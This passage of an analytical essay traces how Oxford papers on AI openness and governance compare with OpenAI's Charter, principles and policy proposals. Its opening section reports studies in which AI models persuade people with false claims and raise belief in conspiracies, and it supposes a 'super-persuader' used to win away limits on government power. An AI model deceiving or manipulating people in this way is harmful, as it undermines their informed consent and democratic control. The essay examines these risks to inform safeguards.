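They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly finds no evidence that the strong effects in studies carry over to the real world. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, however, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

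These findings are less reassuring about consent than about elections. Consent has to be requested openly, and the person being asked often has a reason to listen, such as wanting a loan or a job. The openly persuasive conversation, which had the large effect, is therefore the more relevant test. It also matters less that the effect fades, since a signature can bind someone after they have changed their mind. A waiting period before a deal becomes final would be a simple safeguard against today's systems, though a super-persuader could use that time to continue persuading.

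How an AI persuades people also matters. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. If an AI gave someone true and relevant reasons, their consent might be better informed than usual. But listeners may not be able to tell persuasion from manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of lying.

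Some evidence suggests that an AI adviser could help. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, but a later correction reversed the increase. Instructing the model to be accurate also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. Requiring AIs to tell the truth might therefore be an easier way to protect people than giving everyone a guardian.

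A guardian would also have to be independent, because one from the company that wants the signature would offer little protection. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if everyone uses the same few AI systems, the companies that build them could decide which positions those systems argue for.

### Fast government and accountability

One objection to the second process aim is that fast, decisive government leaves less room for participation and accountability. Legislatures debate decisions and courts review them partly to slow rulers down. Cremer and Kemp's evidence on emergency powers suggests that measures passed in a hurry can last for decades.

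Bostrom and colleagues reply that a new situation affects different norms differently. People may have to abandon some norms, reinterpret others and guard others more carefully. For example, they consider three reasons to value political participation. It brings more information into decisions, but a superintelligent AI might already have that information. It ensures that decisions reflect many people's interests, but an AI might be able to work out what people want without asking them. Participation might also be good in itself, and this could remain true even if the other reasons failed. Or people might come to think it perverse to insist on taking part when they only make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues present these as possibilities and don't argue that participation should end.

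Participation would still matter even if an AI knew exactly what everyone wants, because elections let people remove a ruler who ignores them. Such an AI is no use to people if whoever controls it has no reason to care what they want. Bostrom and colleagues list accountability among the principles that AI could undermine, but they do not examine it the way they examine consent and participation. They also do not say who would decide which norms to relax. If the government decides, it has an interest in relaxing the norms that restrain it.

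The super-persuader makes this worse because it can rob a vote of its meaning, just as it can an individual's consent. A government with such a system could win a referendum to abolish the limits on its power. If it could also change the constitution quickly, opponents would have little time to respond. Speed and adaptability are therefore safest where other institutions can check the government and have AI of comparable quality.

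The alternative in the second aim largely avoids the conflict. If governments could slow AI development, they could keep their elections, debates and court reviews. They would still have to act decisively once to create a way to slow it, but they could do that through ordinary procedures if they started early enough.

### Openness as a research norm

Scientific openness is one of the norms that Bostrom and colleagues think may need revision. In a footnote to the 2018 version, they write that most basic research treats curiosity, openness and intellectual achievement as the highest standards, but that people who judge AI research may also have to consider how others will use a finding and how it will affect competition between developers. This mild proposal would let a journal or laboratory count a paper's dangers against it, but it isn't a call for researchers to publish less in general.

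The footnote belongs to the heavily revised process section, and the abstract of the 2016 version does not mention openness. The remark may therefore date from 2018 or later.

Bostrom had already made more specific recommendations in his slides for a January 2017 talk, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*. He recommended "openness for now", and said that leading groups that trust one another should meanwhile prepare to coordinate or pool their research later. They should also develop the ability to withhold science and algorithms until sharing them is safe, and commit credibly to sharing benefits and influence.

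## What the Oxford papers contributed to OpenAI's course

In the openness paper of April 2016, Bostrom described a project that starts out open and closes later, which is roughly the course OpenAI then took. The Oxford papers may have anticipated, justified or caused OpenAI's retreat from openness, and each claim needs its own evidence. A forecast can come true even if no one at the company read it, and good reasons for secrecy may not be the ones the company acted on.

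### What Bostrom anticipated

Bostrom presented opening early and closing later as an option but didn't predict that OpenAI would do it. He did foresee two weaknesses that fit OpenAI well: outsiders can't rely on openness that a developer can end, and a laboratory may publish partly to attract researchers.

Bostrom did not foresee how much money would matter. He expected computing power to separate developers once they all had the same algorithms, but he didn't consider that a non-profit might have to raise billions to buy it and then owe investors a return. He was ahead of the public on openness, but OpenAI's founders had privately discussed becoming less open before he finished his paper.

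### Dates and drafts

Altman wanted to discuss what to open-source as early as June 2015, before OpenAI existed. On 2 January 2016, Sutskever told his co-founders that OpenAI should become less open as AI came nearer. Bostrom finished his paper on openness that April, and it was public by 4 May.

Someone at OpenAI could have seen a draft of Bostrom's paper, but Sutskever was responding only to Alexander's essay in his email. The founders don't mention Bostrom in any of their messages from May 2015 to April 2016 in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The collection is incomplete, because it contains only what came out through the lawsuit and what OpenAI chose to publish, but it contains no sign that either paper started the retreat.

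Oxford's ideas could have reached OpenAI indirectly, through Hassabis. Sutskever was answering a warning from Hassabis, who had written that there were "other important considerations" besides Alexander's. Bostrom thanks Hassabis for comments on the openness paper, so the two may already have discussed the subject. But the ideas could equally have gone from DeepMind to Oxford.

Bostrom's 2014 book is more likely to have influenced the founders than either paper. The University of Oxford's case study quotes Musk's public endorsement: "Worth reading Superintelligence. We need to be super careful with AI." But Musk doesn't seem to have taken his position on openness from the book, because he went on to argue that everyone should have AI.

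### People who worked with both

The dates leave open whether the papers influenced how OpenAI carried out its plan. In the Charter of April 2018, OpenAI wrote that it had refined its strategy "over the past two years", with feedback from many people inside and outside the company, whom it did not name. That period began at about the time Bostrom finished the openness paper.

Several candidates had links to Oxford. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, set out a research agenda that he had first drafted in July 2017. He asks how developers might close AI research completely or in part, and when a state should get involved, and he refers readers to Bostrom's openness paper. Like the two papers, the agenda thanks people who worked at OpenAI or helped to govern it:

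| Person | Oxford works that thank them | Role at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Both papers | Safety researcher from 2017 |
| Jack Clark | Policy paper | Strategy and communications director by April 2018 |
| Miles Brundage | Both papers and Dafoe's agenda | Policy researcher from 2018 |
| Dario Amodei | Dafoe's agenda | Research leader in 2018 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Dafoe's agenda | Board member from 2017 |

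At least some influential people at OpenAI had therefore almost certainly come across Bostrom's argument by 2018. But an acknowledgement doesn't show that the argument changed anyone's mind, and the names in the policy paper come from its 2018 version, so those people may not have seen the first version. Brundage worked at Oxford until August 2018, so his move to OpenAI can't explain the Charter, although he was at OpenAI for the staged release of GPT-2.

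Karnofsky, who headed Open Philanthropy, is the clearest link between Bostrom's work and power inside OpenAI, and this link again starts with the book *Superintelligence*. According to the University of Oxford, he named it as one of the things that convinced him that advanced AI was an important risk. Open Philanthropy then recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

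*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that grew out of a 2017 workshop, appeared in February 2018, two months before the Charter. Its 26 authors included Brundage, Dafoe and Flynn from Oxford and Clark and Amodei from OpenAI. They suggested exploring new approaches to openness, such as assessing the risks of some research before publishing it and giving people access to some systems through a central licence. OpenAI did something like the risk assessment with GPT-2 and something like the central licensing with GPT-3.

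This is better evidence that Oxford influenced OpenAI's release policy than anything linking that policy to Bostrom's paper. But OpenAI's staff may have contributed those ideas themselves. OpenAI also influenced Oxford. The policy paper by Bostrom and colleagues cites a set of safety tests that OpenAI released in 2016, a blog post by Christiano and a New Yorker profile of Altman.

Oxford claims little influence on OpenAI in the case study of its own impact. The case study lists both papers among the underlying research and says that Oxford researchers worked closely with DeepMind and the Bank of England, among others. It mentions OpenAI only in connection with a 2020 report on how AI developers can prove their claims about safety, which recommended outside audits and incident reporting. OpenAI said it would adopt several of the recommendations. Oxford would have had every reason to include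 good evidence that its papers had shaped the Charter or the release of GPT-2, if it had any. But the case study is short, and the university may have left out influence that it couldn't document.

### The Charter compared with Bostrom's advice

| Bostrom's advice | OpenAI's Charter | Likeness |
|---|---|---|
| A project might start open and close "at the appropriate time" | OpenAI publishes most of its research but expects safety and security concerns to reduce this | Close |
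| Developers should share safety techniques | OpenAI expects sharing safety research to become more important and will promote its wide adoption | Close |
| A tight race may leave no time for safety work | Late development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions" | Very close |
| Developers could endorse developing advanced AI only for the common good | OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" | Close |
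| Developers could pledge to collaborate | OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to success, and assist it | OpenAI goes further |
| Developers could hold stock in one another or run joint research ventures | No such commitment | None |
| Projects should be open about goals, plans and governance | OpenAI states its goals but not who will decide what they require | Partial |

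Much of this list is what any developer worried about safety might write. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone sees a 50 percent chance that Bostrom's paper influenced the Charter. If a similarity this close had a 90 percent chance of appearing with influence and a 60 percent chance without it, seeing it should raise their estimate only to 60 percent. The worry about a race late in AI development is more distinctive, but OpenAI could have found it in the 2013 race model, Alexander's essay or Sutskever's email.

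The promise to assist a rival is OpenAI's most original contribution. Bostrom suggested formal or informal pledges of collaboration, but not that a developer should promise to give up the race. In the model he built with Armstrong and Shulman, a leader 0.3 ahead of a fully hostile rival in capability runs a 70 percent chance of disaster. If OpenAI is that rival and the leader is certain OpenAI will withdraw, the leader can take every precaution, which reduces the chance to zero.

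The promise has no effect when OpenAI itself is ahead, because its rivals have promised nothing in return. Even if OpenAI stopped competing and helped the leader, the leader would still have to hurry if a third developer were close behind. OpenAI also kept wide discretion. It decides which projects share its values and settles the details case by case, and it says only that a typical trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years. When several companies are within months of one another, OpenAI could nearly always say that no rival was clearly ahead.

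The Charter does not promise to disclose what OpenAI's systems can do. But in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) told a congressional subcommittee the same month that measuring and forecasting AI progress was one of three subjects he would concentrate on. That is close to Bostrom's reason for openness about capabilities, that it helps society prepare.

### Openness about goals and governance

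OpenAI departed furthest from Bostrom's advice in how it informed the public about itself. He valued openness about goals and governance partly because it builds trust, which requires a developer to explain changes to its goals. According to Gioino (2026), OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine years. The agreements that stopped staff from criticising the company also kept the public from learning how it worked, and were unrelated to keeping dangerous technology secret.

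In *Our principles*, Altman (April 2026) sets out five principles and promises that OpenAI will be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". The new principles omit the Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it, and Altman doesn't explain the omission or say whether they replace the Charter. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such cooperation might do more good than the old promise, because it could involve every leading developer, but Altman's statement commits OpenAI to less.

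Outsiders know more about OpenAI's legal structure than they used to. Not For Private Gain (2026) could list the non-profit's powers over the company and check them against the terms of the 2025 restructuring. But knowing who holds these powers is less useful if nobody outside can see how they use them. The group also had to specify what OpenAI should include in a forthcoming report so that the public and the attorneys general could better judge its progress.

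### Whether the papers justify the retreat

Bostrom's argument for secrecy applies only when superintelligence is close. For the near term he concluded that "pretty much any form of increased openness is desirable". Someone who thought in 2019 or 2020 that superintelligence was still far off would therefore have found more support in his paper for releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3 than for withholding them.

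OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it feared misuse, whereas Bostrom's case against openness is about rival developers. Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2's weights "misplaced", though he says that worry led to OpenAI's strategy of releasing increasingly capable systems step by step so that society can adapt. Those releases give people some of the foresight Bostrom wanted, but they also show rivals what is possible, as o1 did.

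Bostrom's argument fits GPT-4 best, since the details OpenAI withheld were mainly useful to companies that could afford to compete with it. Even in that case, the argument supports secrecy only to the extent that OpenAI used its lead to work on safety. It does not support an exclusive licence to Microsoft or secrecy about how OpenAI treats its staff.

The policy paper says even less about whether OpenAI should have become less open. But its aims can be used to judge what the company has become, because Bostrom and colleagues meant them to apply to some corporations as well as governments.

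### AI safety

OpenAI's structure gives safety more legal protection than an ordinary company's would. According to Not For Private Gain, the non-profit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, its safety committee oversees safety and security decisions, and the company may consider only its mission when making those decisions.

OpenAI (2026) also supports laws that would bind its competitors. In its June 2026 policy agenda, it asks Congress to require government evaluations of the most capable models and to prioritize monitoring progress towards AI that improves itself. It also suggests considering playbooks for containing dangerous models and international bodies to coordinate on risks. OpenAI wants a comprehensive federal framework, once one exists, to override state laws on the same risks. This would help safety only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the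 state laws.

These measures address the part of the aim that concerns caution. Bostrom and colleagues also want to know how much effort goes into safety, adjusted for quality, but neither the agenda nor Altman's principles gives a figure. OpenAI once pledged 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligence, a promise that outsiders could have measured. It dissolved the team in May 2024 while the team was still short of resources, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIが非営利法人の支配下にある営利企業への組織再編を完了した*, from a Japanese website that records complaints against AI companies.

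### Universal benefit

The aim of universal benefit is that everyone put at risk by superintelligence should get a share of the gains. OpenAI pursues this mainly through its non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation's stake in OpenAI consisted of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that this makes the foundation the richest charity in the United States and also covers its recent grants.

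| | Total | For each of 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation's stake at the end of 2025 | $167 billion | About $20 |
| Grants it approved in the eight months to December 2026 | $1 billion | About 12 cents |
| Grants it made in 2025 | $41 million | Half a cent |

A stake is worth more as a share of future gains than these sums suggest. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company with a yearly profit of $5 trillion, which would owe $488 billion under their windfall clause. The foundation held about 26 percent of OpenAI after the restructuring. If it still held that share and received 26 percent of the same profit, it would get $1.3 trillion. Unlike the clause, a stake pays out at any level of profit. But new share issues could shrink the stake, and the foundation decides which projects to support, so the girl in Azerbaijan has no claim to the money.

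OpenAI's proposals for governments would give some people a firmer claim to a share of AI's benefits. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), its set of ideas for the move towards superintelligence, includes a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in growth from AI, along with higher taxes on capital gains and lower taxes on wages, according to Fortune (2026). If each country set up its own fund, people in countries without large AI companies might get very little, although they would face the same risk of extinction as everyone else.

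### Continuity

The same paper fits the aim of continuity better. It proposes safety nets that would start automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). If AI put many people out of work within months, they would not have to wait for a legislature to act. The fund and the taxes would also counter the shift of income from workers to owners that Bostrom and colleagues feared.

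OpenAI's conduct partly works against its proposals. Its restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits, so more of the gains from a very large success would go to shareholders. The company is also buying enormous amounts of computing power. This may make AI cheap enough for everyone, as Altman says it will, but it also concentrates control, because whoever owns the computers decides who can use them.

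Goldman (2026) reports that critics called the paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism". That seems too harsh, because the paper's tax proposals would cost OpenAI's shareholders money. Still, OpenAI pays nothing unless a government adopts the proposals, whereas it could have kept a cap on profits without government action.

### Adaptability

Altman's fifth principle and one of the policy paper's aims are both called "adaptability". Bostrom and colleagues want societies to be able to revise laws and norms that no longer fit, whereas Altman means that OpenAI will update its own positions as it learns more. For example, he can imagine giving users less freedom for a time to make society more resilient.

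Bostrom's criticism of reversible openness applies here too. A company should change its mind when the facts change, but others can't rely much on a principle that OpenAI can revise whenever it likes. Altman's promise to be transparent about changes would reduce the problem if OpenAI kept it. The policy agenda comes closer to what the Oxford authors meant, since new safety nets and international bodies would help whole societies adjust.

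Some of the wording is also similar. Altman wants a future "where everyone can have an excellent life", and the policy paper refers to giving everybody "an excellent quality of life". This isn't evidence of borrowing, because anyone might have chosen those words and neither Altman's principles nor the policy agenda mentions the Oxford papers.

### Later research on when to publish

The papers' effect on other research is easier to trace. In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe treated Bostrom's main worry about openness as a hypothesis that still needed testing. He asked whether races are more dangerous when the leader has a small margin, and pointed to an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the competitors are far apart.

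Two years later, Toby Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about attackers rather than rival developers in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They ask whether publishing research does more to help people who want to misuse AI or people who want to prevent misuse. Publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the same thing anyway or lack the skill to use it. It helps defenders more if an effective countermeasure exists and can spread easily.

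AI researchers had borrowed many of their ideas about disclosure from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers because the software's maker can write a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers can't assume this holds for AI. If a model writes convincing lies, for instance, no patch can stop people from believing them.

Their framework leads to different conclusions about different parts of OpenAI's record. The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found in cryptography can be fixed, but organisations need time to install the fix, so publishing the details helps attackers at first and does less harm later. The only technical defence against misuse of GPT-2's weights was an imperfect detector. Publishing GPT-4's design would have helped few attackers, so the best safety argument for keeping it secret is still Bostrom's argument about rivals,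 which depends on how the leading developer uses the time its lead provides.
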